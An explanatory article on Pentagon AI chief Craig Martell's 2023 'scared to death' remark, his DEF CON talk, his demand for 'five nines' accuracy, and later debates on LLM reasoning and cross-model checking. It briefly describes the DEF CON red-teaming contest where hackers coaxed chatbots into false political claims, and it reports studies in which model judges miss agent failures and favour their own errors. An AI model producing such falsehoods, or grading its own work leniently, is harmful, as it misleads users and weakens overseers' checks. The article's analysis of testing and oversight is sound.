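# Craig Martell's "scared to death" remark about generative AI

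## What Martell said in May 2023, and where

Craig Martell, an American computer scientist, was the first Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer of the US Department of Defense, from June 2022 until the spring of 2024. On 3 May 2023, at a conference in Baltimore, he answered a question about generative AI by saying that he was "scared to death". Defence reporters put the phrase in their headlines, and people have associated it with him since, though they often wrongly place it at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August of that year.

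Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or code. DefenseScoop (2023) contrasted it that week with older systems that organise or identify existing data. Martell was talking mostly about one kind, the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. An LLM learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. It writes by picking a likely continuation of the words so far, adding it and repeating, which is enough to answer questions and write at length. No step in this procedure checks a sentence against the facts, and a false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one and sound just as assured. When a model presents a false statement as fact, people in the field call it a hallucination.

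CDAO stands for both Martell's title and the office he ran. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the office's creation in December 2021 and had its chief report directly to her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO's own history says it absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data analytics programme named Advana. The new chief was to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, remove obstacles to their adoption, and build the infrastructure the rest of the military would need to use them. When Martell said he was scared, his job included "accelerating the adoption" of these technologies, according to the Department of Defense's appointment notice, *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence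 Officer*.

Martell also had a background in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language and from which LLMs come. He had specialised in it as a tenured professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. NLET's *Craig Martell*, its profile of him as a volunteer adviser, dates his years at the school from 2003 to 2015. He then led AI teams at LinkedIn, and later ran machine learning at Dropbox and at the ride-hailing company Lyft, his last post before the Pentagon.

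### The question and the answer

The Baltimore conference was TechNet Cyber, run by the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association (AFCEA) for military technologists and the companies that sell to them. Martell spoke there on the Wednesday in a fireside chat. Generative AI was a side topic. In AFCEA's write-up, *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*, most of the conversation is about data: who owns it, how often someone updates it, and why the department should treat it as a product with customers instead of an asset to guard. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*, the room was full of software vendors, many of them selling AI.

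Martell was then asked what he thought of generative AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer 'scared to death' of potential for AI* (2023) has the fullest wording of his answer: "Yeah, I'm scared to death. That's my opinion." AFCEA printed the same two sentences without the "Yeah". Defense One quoted only "I'm scared to death" and said in its own words that he feared how people might use ChatGPT and similar consumer tools. The calendar date comes from Global Government Forum's *Agencies 'don't have the tools' to head off ChatGPT threat* (2023), which appeared eight days later. Its quotations follow the wording of the two earlier news stories, including an ellipsis in the same place, so it is probably not an independent source for what he said. But its date matches the "Wednesday" given by AFCEA and Defense One.

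All these accounts are excerpts, and they disagree on the order in which he made his points. The words "scared to death" are well established, but exactly what scared him is less certain, because he went on to describe two different worries.

### Two fears

In the passage that Breaking Defense quoted, Martell distinguished his fear about using ChatGPT from "fears about our adversaries using it".

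Martell's fear about using generative AI was that people would rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. He said ChatGPT's training had made it fluent: "It speaks fluently and authoritatively. So you believe it even when it's wrong." He added that these systems don't understand context as humans do. In his example, reported by Defense One, the technology industry critic Aza Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old to an LLM and received romantic advice about a 45-year-old man, where almost any adult would have recognized the danger.

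Martell placed part of the blame on the companies. He said users trust the tools too much, while providers have not built in the right safeguards or a way for anyone to check the output before acting on it. He told the audience that if you ask ChatGPT whether you can trust it, the reply amounts to a very long "No", with advice to verify the answer yourself. Such a disclaimer leaves the checking to users without giving them the means to do it. Martell still held users responsible for checking. "If you don't validate it, then you're being irresponsible," he said, according to AFCEA, and he advised people to use ChatGPT only for fun unless they were willing to track down the sources.

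Martell also feared that an adversary of the United States could use the same fluent prose to spread disinformation among Americans. He called ChatGPT "a perfect tool" for this and said that the means the country needed to detect such text and warn people about it did not exist. "We are behind in that fight," he said.

Both fears start from the observation that fluent text persuades, and the quotations as printed move directly from one to the other, but the two fears call for different remedies. With overtrust, nobody intends to deceive anyone, so a more accurate model, or a good way to check its answers, would reduce the problem. Greater accuracy does little against a propagandist, who wants well-written falsehoods. Overtrust also puts the user at risk, who at least knows that a machine wrote the answer, while propaganda puts at risk a reader who may not know.

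His request to the vendors in front of him was ambiguous in the same way. "Don't just sell us the generation," he told them, and urged them to work on detection. Defense One took this to mean tools that tell machine-written content from human writing, but in AFCEA's longer quotation he asks for tools to "decide when it's right and when it's wrong". A perfect detector of machine-written text would help a citizen reading an anonymous post, but not an analyst who has asked ChatGPT a question and wants to know if the answer is true. Martell seems to have wanted both kinds of tool, and Breaking Defense also reports that he pressed industry for tools to make sure that generated material, from text to images, is accurate.

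Martell was not necessarily against the military using AI, even where the stakes are very high, according to Defense One's paraphrase of his remarks. He objected that tools this easy to use give the impression that nobody has to do the hard work of training and monitoring them. "No model ever survives first contact with the world," he said. Developers can only train a model on old data, so every model is already out of date on delivery, and the buyer needs ways to check whether it still does what it was bought to do.

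This is standard thinking for someone who has run machine learning at a ride-hailing company, and it applies to any model, not only to LLMs. It may also help explain why ChatGPT worried him more than AI in general did. A company that forecasts how many people will want a ride at six o'clock can compare the forecast with the actual number at six and track the error. Free text comes with no such measure, so somebody has to read it and know, or find out, which parts are wrong.

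### The reply from Skinner and Wallace

Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who directed the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing and communications, gave a keynote at the same conference the day before Martell appeared. According to HSToday, Skinner used ChatGPT to draft his opening remarks and voice software to deliver them, and told the audience only afterwards. He then said that generative AI was probably among the most disruptive technologies in a very long time, and that those who understood both how to use it and how to protect themselves against it would have the high ground.

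Reporters put Martell's remark to Skinner on the Wednesday. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying he was "not scared of generative AI" and reported that he expected it to be a challenge in which the department's innovative spirit would shine. Defense One quoted him as saying "I'm not scared generally about it", which is slightly weaker, and "generally" and "generative" are easy to confuse in a recording. Defense One also reported his caution that this had to be a national-level issue. MeriTalk reported that at the same round table he rejected recent calls from industry leaders to pause generative AI research, arguing that America's adversaries would not pause theirs. He expected the technology to do more for novices who want to write malware than for those adversaries.

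Skinner and Martell were mostly answering different questions, although the press set them against each other and their moods certainly differed. Skinner was concerned with who would gain an advantage from generative AI, and he granted that part of the task was protecting against it. Martell worried about whether people can rely on what it produces, but he does not ask for a pause in any of these accounts. Skinner's stunt lends Martell some support, since it depended on an audience mistaking synthetic speech for the general's own until he told them otherwise.

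The disagreement was more concrete over how to use the tools. Stephen Wallace, DISA's chief technology officer, told reporters that the agency was looking at generative AI for back-office work, drafting contracts and data labelling, which means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. He said the department could not "people our way out of problems" and that this was a way to augment its teams. Martell said of AI labelling tools, "They just don't work," according to Defense One. He said it does work to have experts in a field tell the machine that this is an A and that is a B. It is not clear that he was responding to Wallace, and neither man offered figures. Still, his objection follows from his larger argument, because labelling errors go into the next model, where they are much harder to see than errors in a drafted contract that a lawyer can check.

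### What the headlines did

In their headlines, Defense One wrote that the Pentagon's AI chief was scared to death "of ChatGPT", and Breaking Defense wrote that he was scared "of potential for AI in disinformation". Martell didn't explicitly say either. He was asked about generative AI, with ChatGPT as the familiar example, and he didn't specify in his answer what scared him.

The Breaking Defense headline is the more misleading of the two because it mentions only one of Martell's fears, though the story itself reports both. A reader who saw only that headline would think he was worried about foreign propaganda, and would miss his worry that the Pentagon's own staff would believe a wrong answer. AFCEA's write-up explains the remark entirely by overtrust and never mentions disinformation, while Defense One puts overtrust first and adds disinformation with a "moreover". The Defense One headline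 is less misleading, but it presents a view about a class of systems as a view about one product. Neither the headlines nor the reported remarks concern machines that outgrow human control.

### How the remark moved to Las Vegas

Martell spoke at DEF CON. The convention's listing, *Shall we play a game*, lists a 45-minute talk on the Friday afternoon about why a model that speaks like a human does not necessarily reason like one. VentureBeat, which published the most detailed press report, dates the talk to 11 August 2023.

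The phrase "scared to death" does not appear in VentureBeat's report, the listing, The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*, or the account by WeLiveSecurity (2023). Englund, writing from inside the Pentagon in *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*, described the convention and Martell's part in it without the phrase. So did Richter (2023), a founder of a security company, in the summary *DefCon 31*. This doesn't prove that Martell didn't say it there, but WeLiveSecurity's writer quoted his call to "go hack the hell out of those things" and would probably have quoted "scared to death" too. The Decoder credits its picture of the talk to DEFCONConference, the name of the convention's video channel, so a recording that could settle the matter probably exists. Martell made the remark in Baltimore and may have repeated it on stage at DEF CON, but none of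 these accounts reports that he did.

It is unclear how the two events came to be confused. One possible source is SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an interview from late 2023. Its introduction describes Martell as alarmed by the potential of systems like ChatGPT to deceive and sow disinformation, and the next sentence says that his DEF CON talk was a huge hit. A hurried reader could easily merge the two events. The convention's programme would have added to the confusion, since it included a public contest in which hackers earned points for getting AI models to produce false claims about political figures (Michigan Public, 2023).

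The correction changes how the remark reads. Martell made it in May, when someone asked for his opinion on stage in front of people selling AI. His August talk had a title and theme that the convention had announced beforehand, and it came just after the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, a group under his office, to study where generative AI could be used safely.

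## The DEF CON talk of August 2023

The title of Martell's DEF CON talk began with "Shall we play a game?", a line from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer almost starts a nuclear war. In Englund's retelling for the Pentagon, a high-school student accidentally breaks into the computer and starts a game of Global Thermonuclear War. He saves the world by getting the machine to play against itself until it learns that nobody can win. The abstract in the DEF CON listing mentions both the film and a real incident in 1979, when a simulation led NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, to believe that a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack was under way.

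The real incident in 1979 fits Martell's argument better than *WarGames* does, because people believed convincing output that was false, which is the kind of mistake he had come to talk about. In the film, the computer controls the missiles and eventually reasons its way to the right conclusion.

Martell taught machine learning part-time at Northeastern University, and according to VentureBeat he ran the session like a lecture, repeatedly asking the audience for answers. He also asked for their help, saying, "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks." Without that knowledge, he argued, the Pentagon could not decide what it would accept from an LLM, and so could not push industry to build one it could use. The security news site OODA Loop reported that his office had timed the announcement of Task Force Lima to the convention. When he asked for help with the project, it had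 been public for a day.

The Decoder reported in its headline and opening sentence that Martell warned against the use of generative AI in the military. The rest of the article describes a narrower warning against using LLMs without effective ways to validate their output. Martell also said that LLMs had many good uses, including coding, and that his team was starting to look for more.

Hackers at the same convention were already doing what he asked. Thousands spent the weekend trying to break chatbots, with the approval of the White House and the companies that built them, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2023). Losey, a lawyer who took part, counted 2,244 contestants and more than 165,000 messages over two and a half days in *DefCon Chronicles*. He needed about 35 of his 50 minutes to get one false political claim out of a model, and then ran out of time trying to make another misstate the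 law. A contest like this can show which errors are possible, but Martell also needed to know how often ordinary users would meet them, and it can't show that because the contestants are looking for errors on purpose.

### From fluency to acceptability conditions

Martell started from next-word prediction. WeLiveSecurity gives translation as an example. The source sentence leaves perhaps five suitable next words at most, so the most likely one is often right. The strict format of computer code also narrows the choice. Ordinary conversation allows far more continuations, so a likely one is less likely to be true. This is a reason to expect different error rates in different tasks.

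Martell then said, "We evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings," and he thought that fluency dupes us. A few months earlier, the cognitive scientists Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) had described the same mistake in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, calling it the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. The inference is usually safe with humans, because someone who talks coherently about a subject for a long time generally knows something about it. The researchers note that people made the same mistake with Eliza, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s.

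Mahowald and colleagues separate formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using it to reason, describe the world or get something done. They judged the LLMs of the time to be near human level in the first and patchy in the second. They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language respond when people read or speak, but not when they do arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost almost all language to a stroke can still play chess. This is good evidence that humans can think without language, but weaker evidence about machines, which don't have to divide the work as a brain does. It supports Martell only in showing that the two abilities can be separate.

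Fluency is harmful when users can't easily spot the errors, and Martell worried that they often can't, because people tend to ask an LLM about things they don't know. He called this one of its real values, but someone without expertise then has to do what he called high "cognitive load" work to find out whether the answer is right. He asked the audience how easy it would be to find the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text. Losey similarly advised future contestants to stick to subjects they know, since the winners had reportedly been quick to find well-known errors in mathematics and other technical fields.

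Martell's own example was easy to check. He had asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that he was the character Stephen Baldwin played in *The Usual Suspects*. The film and the actor are real, and the answer reads like ordinary film trivia. Martell knew at once that it was wrong, and a stranger could have found out with a short web search. He called people who skip such checks lazy, which WeLiveSecurity's writer found a little strong. The word also fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because if checking takes expertise that users lack, many of the people who don't check answers are unable to.

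The reports are less clear about who or what should do the checking. According to WeLiveSecurity, the talk suggested that a human has to be involved and that one model should not validate another's output. According to The Decoder, Martell wanted reliable mechanisms to validate output automatically. These accounts are compatible if the automatic check doesn't use an LLM. A compiler, for instance, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, however plausible it looks, although it will accept valid code that does the wrong thing.

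Martell therefore proposed acceptability conditions, his term for the measured error limits that a model must meet before it is used for a given task. The Decoder compares them to the standards for self-driving cars. He gave examples that week in an interview for Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023). A first draft of a document was fine, because he would edit it and his career would depend on it being correct. A quick summary of a lot of text for a legal document might also be fine if a procedure made it easy to check. The risk of hallucination was too high for "anything kinetic", meaning the use of lethal weapons.

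In these examples, the limit depends on more than the model's error rate. The expected harm from a use is roughly the number of questions, times the share answered wrongly, times the share of those errors that nobody catches in time, times the average harm from each uncaught error. A mediocre model is tolerable if a reviewer catches nearly all of its errors. If a model gets 1 in 100 answers wrong, the reviewer would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors to bring uncaught errors down to 1 in 100,000 answers.

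### Five nines

In Martell's best-known example, a soldier in the field asks an LLM how to set up a new piece of technology. "I need five nines of correctness," Martell said, meaning 99.999 percent. He said he could not accept a hallucination that told the soldier to connect widget A to widget B, "and it blows up". The greatest concern in his argument is a user like this soldier, who asks because he doesn't know the answer and has neither the time nor the means to check it.

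Engineers normally use "five nines" for uptime, the share of time that a system is running. *Availability in the Age of AI* (2026), which describes running LLMs in a commercial service, notes that this standard allows 5.26 minutes of downtime a year. An LLM can meet it and still fail the customer, since the reply may arrive on time and in the right format but contain the wrong order. Martell applied the familiar number to the correctness of answers, which is much harder to measure than uptime because operators notice an outage but can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

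Simple arithmetic shows why Martell might want "five nines," or 99.999 percent accuracy. If soldiers put 10,000 questions a day to a model that is right 99 percent of the time, they get about 100 wrong answers daily. At five nines, they get about one every ten days. The difference is more serious in tasks with several steps. If each of ten steps is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10). About one task in ten therefore fails, compared with about one in 10,000 when each step reaches five nines.

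Showing that a model has five nines is much harder. Suppose testers ask it *n* questions and it gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1 in 100,000, the probability of this would be 0.99999 to the power *n*. For 100,000 questions that is about 37 percent, so even a perfect score on a test of that size is weak evidence. The probability drops to 5 percent only when *n* reaches ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.99999, or about 299,600. Testers therefore need roughly 300,000 answers without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the model makes one error, they need about 474,000 answers in total.

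Somebody also has to know the right answer to each question. At five minutes apiece, checking 300,000 answers would take one expert 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. The answer key would also have to be extremely accurate, because with one mistake per thousand entries, a perfect model would be marked wrong 300 times. The messages at the DEF CON contest were spread over models from eight companies. Even if every message had been a fair test question and no model had made a mistake, all of them together would not have been enough to establish five nines for one model.

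The result would also hold only for questions like those in the test. Martell's soldier is asking about new equipment, where old test questions are least likely to resemble the real ones. If the developer updates the model, the old result no longer applies. Sven Cattell, who founded the group that ran the contest, had proposed in an article Losey quotes that contracts state how well a model will perform, how the parties will measure this, and how quickly the vendor must fix a shortfall. Martell was asking for something close to this, though Cattell also wanted outsiders to be able to audit the figures.

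For some military uses, it is hard to define an error. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, accepts reliability as a standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle find out whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the model if it was wrong. It treats LLMs that help with intelligence analysis or planning as a different challenge. There is no correct answer to check a plan against, so five nines of correctness has no clear meaning there.

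A VentureBeat subheading presented the number as something future LLMs need, but Martell doesn't seem to have meant it for every use. WeLiveSecurity reports that the right number of hallucinations might be zero for a life-and-death decision on the battlefield, while 20 percent might be acceptable for a translation from English to German. It is unclear whether both figures are Martell's or partly the writer's gloss. Either way, they are best read as illustrations, because no finite number of tests can establish an error rate of zero, and the harm done by a 20 percent error rate depends on whether the translated text is a menu or a ceasefire.

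None of these reports raises the objection that the five-nines standard has no baseline. If the soldier can't ask the LLM, he may leaf through a manual, radio a technician or guess, and none of these is likely to be right 99,999 times in 100,000. A model that is right 99 percent of the time could prevent accidents if it replaces guesswork. The best reply is probably that a model that has the wiring wrong may give the same wrong instructions to every unit that asks, whereas tired technicians mostly make different mistakes. That is a reason to demand more of a model than of a person, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring five nines.

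### Whether LLMs reason

Martell also told the audience that LLMs don't reason. He connected this to hallucination, saying that developers had aimed for fluency and that errors were the result. In 2023 there was a serious case that LLMs don't reason. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, dated the day of the talk, Arkoudas (2023) gave 21 simple problems to GPT-4, then the leading model, and it solved none. He had made up most of the problems and altered the rest so that the model could not simply repeat answers from its training data. He was more troubled by its explanations than by its wrong answers, because he thought of reasoning as deriving the right answer for the right reasons. He granted that people make mistakes too, but said that a person who kept making these would lack basic concepts, such as what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises.

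Arkoudas used a small sample of 21 problems that he chose himself, and he limited his claim to GPT-4. He thought it implausible that an LLM-based system would ever reason as well as a trained engineer, but he didn't think anyone could rule it out in advance. He also pointed out that how a system produces its solutions is a separate question from what solutions it produces. This counts against Martell's argument, as VentureBeat reported it, that a model does not reason because it predicts the next word.

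Others doubted that the tests could settle it. *Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers can use tasks that need no language, such as composing music, to test a person who has lost it, but can test an LLM's reasoning only through language. An LLM may therefore fail because of how a question is worded, or succeed because the phrasing is familiar.

Success on problems nobody has solved before is harder to explain away. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those problems were new, but people had already solved them. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.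 A month later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

These proofs meet the standard that Arkoudas set, since every step in a proof has a justification, and the models could not have copied proofs that did not exist. "LLMs do not reason" is now false as a general statement, though Martell may have been right about the models available when he spoke.

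The ability is less dependable than the best results suggest. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, an April 2026 review of OpenAI's models, found that their reasoning had improved a great deal but that their test scores could still vary with the wording of a question and the tools available. In a 2025 thesis described in Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, Andrew Keith asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to classify the political aims of historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a team of human researchers in 60 percent of cases, and DeepSeek in 53 percent. Those models are now old, and disagreement about a war's aims isn't always an error, but a military analyst's questions look more like Keith's than like a conjecture about waves.

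Martell's case for validation requires only that LLMs are sometimes wrong and that users can't easily tell when, so it holds even if LLMs can reason. A model that reasons perfectly from false information about widget A will still give the soldier a bad instruction, and a clear chain of reasoning may make the instruction more persuasive.

The mathematical results are an example of validation. The proofs of local smoothing and of VP ≠ VNP both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is not an LLM, and how well a proof reads has no effect on the result, so it is the kind of automatic check that would fit both reports of what Martell wanted. Such checks also catch errors by human experts. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the company Axiom Math, reports that the company found errors, most of them minor, in the published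 arguments of a famous human proof of about 15,000 pages when it produced a computer-checked version.

No proof checker like Lean exists for most questions a soldier or an analyst would ask. Better reasoning could still make answers easier to check, for instance if a model cites the manual page it relied on and explains how the instruction follows from it. Better reasoning also weakens the case for having a person check every answer, because people are bad at staying alert for an error that appears once in thousands of replies. As that kind of checking becomes less effective, it becomes more important to measure the error rate before deployment and again whenever the model or the questions change.

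## Martell's later views on checking, hype and general intelligence

A few months after DEF CON, Martell gave the Associated Press an interview, which SecurityWeek republished. "All AI is, really, is counting the past to predict the future," he said, and he didn't think the newest systems were any different. He was sceptical of commercial LLMs because nothing constrains them to tell the truth. When the interviewer asked if China was winning the AI arms race, he called the metaphor somewhat flawed. He argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a set of technologies that the military has to test task by task.

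When asked about attack drones that humans would only supervise, he said the military trains with a technology until it has "justified confidence", which means knowing when the system works and when it might not. As an example, he said he trusted his own car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, but didn't use its lane keeping because it was terrible.

A driver can learn this about a car because drifting out of a lane is obvious. An LLM's errors are harder to notice, so its user may gain unjustified confidence with practice. The uses Martell suggested as low-risk mostly avoid this problem because their output is easy to check. Besides first drafts and code, they included retrieving information, as long as someone can confirm the facts. He added that he was hypothesizing, not setting policy.

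### Can one model check another?

Martell made the same argument to Congress on 22 March 2024, about three weeks before he left the Pentagon. The official transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, had read that ChatGPT planned battles well in a video game, and asked what the military could learn from this. Martell said that generative AI would be most effective at "helping experts be better experts". He thought the demand for AI that lets novices replace experts was dangerous because, as he had argued at DEF CON, novices struggle to check the output.

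Gaetz replied that he saw many novices performing like experts once they had an LLM. Both men may be right, since a novice's answers can improve a great deal on average even if the novice still can't spot the bad ones. Martell said he was "totally onboard" if there was an easy way to check the output. Gaetz said he had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to audit ChatGPT's hallucinations, and ChatGPT to audit Claude's, and that "sometimes that can be a check." The conversation moved on before Martell responded.

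The value of such a check depends on whether the two models fail independently. Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 5 percent and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the rate at which both miss an error is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the rate from 0.25 to 1.2 percent.

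Models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. However, random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

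Tieman and Markou (2026) dealt with both problems in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They then corrected for each model's error rate and for how likely the other models were to give those wrong answers. On the resulting scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The average was about 0.17 for the pairs whose free writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike.

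If the same excess held for two models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, at least one would be wrong on about 9 percent of questions. They would share a wrong answer on roughly 9 to 17 percent of those, or 0.8 to 1.5 percent of all questions. That is three to six times the 0.25 percent expected if their errors were independent. A user who accepted an answer only when the models agreed would still avoid at least two-thirds of the errors. But the models would disagree on about 8 percent of questions, and a novice can't tell which one is right. The remaining errors would be about a thousand times more than Martell's five nines allows.

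The overlap varies with the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code packages that models made up when writing in the Rust programming language. Of the invented modules, 55 percent were produced by more than one model, compared with only 25 percent of the other inventions. A second LLM could therefore approve a module that doesn't exist, while a compiler would reject it.

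The overlap may be larger on questions of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with two-thirds for three independent forecasts. Some of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figure comes from different questions. Still, agreement among the three models gives an intelligence analyst less evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would.

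Gaetz was describing something slightly different, in which one model checks another's answer for faults. His choice of a rival company's model was sensible. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. The study reports that all six accepted their own errors more readily than the others' errors. Tests on small models in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) suggest that it also helps if the second model is clearly more accurate. When two models from different developers were about equally good, the first model's own uncertainty was a better guide to its errors than the second model's reaction.

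Even strong models are unreliable at checking long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested how well six leading models could judge whether AI agents had failed at their work. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of failures that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best scores were 70 percent on software engineering, by GPT-5.5, and 88 percent on operating a computer, by Claude Opus 4.6. If the two shares were equal, those judges would miss 30 and 12 percent of failures, but in practice every model either raised too many false alarms or missed too many failures.

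Martell's reported advice at DEF CON, that one model should not validate another, was therefore too strict if he meant that it never helps. Gaetz's "sometimes" is about right. A second model is an easy way to find many errors in a draft, but it can't give the assurance that Martell wanted for the soldier wiring up new equipment.

### Magic, and what happens after delivery

At the same hearing, Martell said that he was "very bullish" on AI but frustrated with people in industry who "pitch it as magic". When he asked them about specific uses, he said, they named a few they could measure, such as retrieving information or writing first drafts. He thought the promise that AI would reason for people was greatly overhyped. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that part of his complaint outdated, but a vendor's claim about a particular military task still needs to be tested on that task.

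He also objected to the idea that whoever has AI wins and whoever lacks it loses. "It is neither a panacea, nor is it a Pandora's box," he said. Rich McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, pointed out that having or lacking AI could matter a great deal if China seized Taiwan, which makes nearly all the advanced chips. Martell agreed that the chip supply was a national security issue, but said he had been talking about the models themselves. He agreed, too, that particular uses of AI by adversaries were worth worrying about.

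Martell's main regret was that the Pentagon did too little to measure how models go out of date after delivery. He had warned about this in Baltimore and expected it to happen in any war. "They are shipped and we continue to believe," he said of the models. He called measuring this his biggest charge to his successor, Radha Plumb.

### At Lockheed Martin

After the Pentagon, Martell became chief AI officer at Cohesity, a data security company. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in June of that year that he was joining the company, where he became chief technology officer. Three months into the job, he spoke on a panel in Dallas. The moderator, Nina Schick, published the transcript as *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*.

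He discussed his car's cruise control again there and applied the same lesson to Maven, a military system that helps soldiers find targets in images and other data. Its first judgement might be only 60 percent correct, he said, but it arrives much faster than a human's, and a soldier who is an expert at the job then corrects it. He had recommended the same arrangement to Gaetz, and it works only if the soldier can tell which parts are wrong.

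He also returned to the 99.999 percent figure to argue against start-ups that deliver a 70 or 80 percent solution and improve it later. He asked the audience to imagine firing a mortar between a hospital and a school. A soldier can adjust the aim if the shell lands inside a known oval 99 percent of the time, but nobody should fire if there is a 30 percent chance that it lands somewhere else. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't support a 99.999 percent standard, because the mortar he accepts misses its oval once in a hundred shots. That mortar is usable because the crew knows how often it misses and roughly where the shells will fall, and Martell had been asking for the same kind of information about LLMs since 2023.

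In January 2026, Martell complained at an aerospace conference in Orlando that industry had "kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers, Marjorie Censer reported in *Aerospace America*. He asked the audience to imagine delivering an F-35, or the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, and leaving the customer to find out if it worked. In defence especially, he said, the supplier has to get the product right.

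The comparison works well for a product with one purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose LLM doesn't know whether the buyer will use it to summarise emails or to choose targets, and by Martell's reasoning the acceptable error rate depends on the use. The supplier can publish error rates for common tasks and provide tools for measuring others, but the buyer has to define the task and test the model on it. Martell partly accepted this, since he also said "we need to train our people" to evaluate when the tools are useful.

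Martell's employer, Lockheed Martin, has an interest in these arguments. It builds the F-35 and the Artemis capsule, competes with the start-ups he criticised in Dallas, and calls itself "a leading developer of AI/ML solutions" in *Leading Innovations in AI and Machine Learning*. Stricter testing requirements would probably favour a large, established contractor. But two years before he joined the company, Martell had already asked for five nines and told vendors to supply the means of checking, so the job doesn't explain why he holds these views.

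### Artificial general intelligence

None of the press accounts of Martell's DEF CON talk reports that he dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI) as irrelevant to defence, though he is sometimes said to have done so. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Martell didn't mention it in the public part of the 2024 hearing or on the Dallas panel, though he told the Dallas audience that he was "fairly well known for being counter the AI hype".

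The "panacea" remark is probably the closest Martell came to discussing AGI at the hearing. In the transcript, he was arguing that AI is not a single thing and that people should judge it use by use. The Washington Times (2024) presented the remark as a warning against claims that AI could solve or cause "existential problems", which makes it sound like a judgment about AGI.

He also reportedly doubted, in March 2026, that "statistics at scale" will produce cognitive machines. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) announced on 25 March that its author would interview him in Washington that day, but it does not include the remark, so the exact wording is uncertain. The remark would fit what he said in Dallas, where he called all AI "statistics at scale" and described deep learning, the method behind LLMs, as a variant of a standard statistical technique with billions of variables.

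Neither statement implies that AGI is irrelevant. A person can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still think it would transform warfare if someone built it. Martell's view that the military should identify a gap in its capabilities before choosing a technology suggests that he would give AGI a low priority, but he doesn't say so in any of these remarks.

His reason for doubt has the same weakness as his DEF CON argument that a system which predicts the next word can't be reasoning. His better argument is that the world changes. In Dallas he imagined a model that had learned to tell roads from cattle paths, and said it might no longer recognise a road cratered by bombs. A person would recognise that road at once without having seen one like it. A system that could do the same across most subjects would be close to AGI, so the example shows a weakness of narrow models but doesn't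 show whether more general ones will share it.

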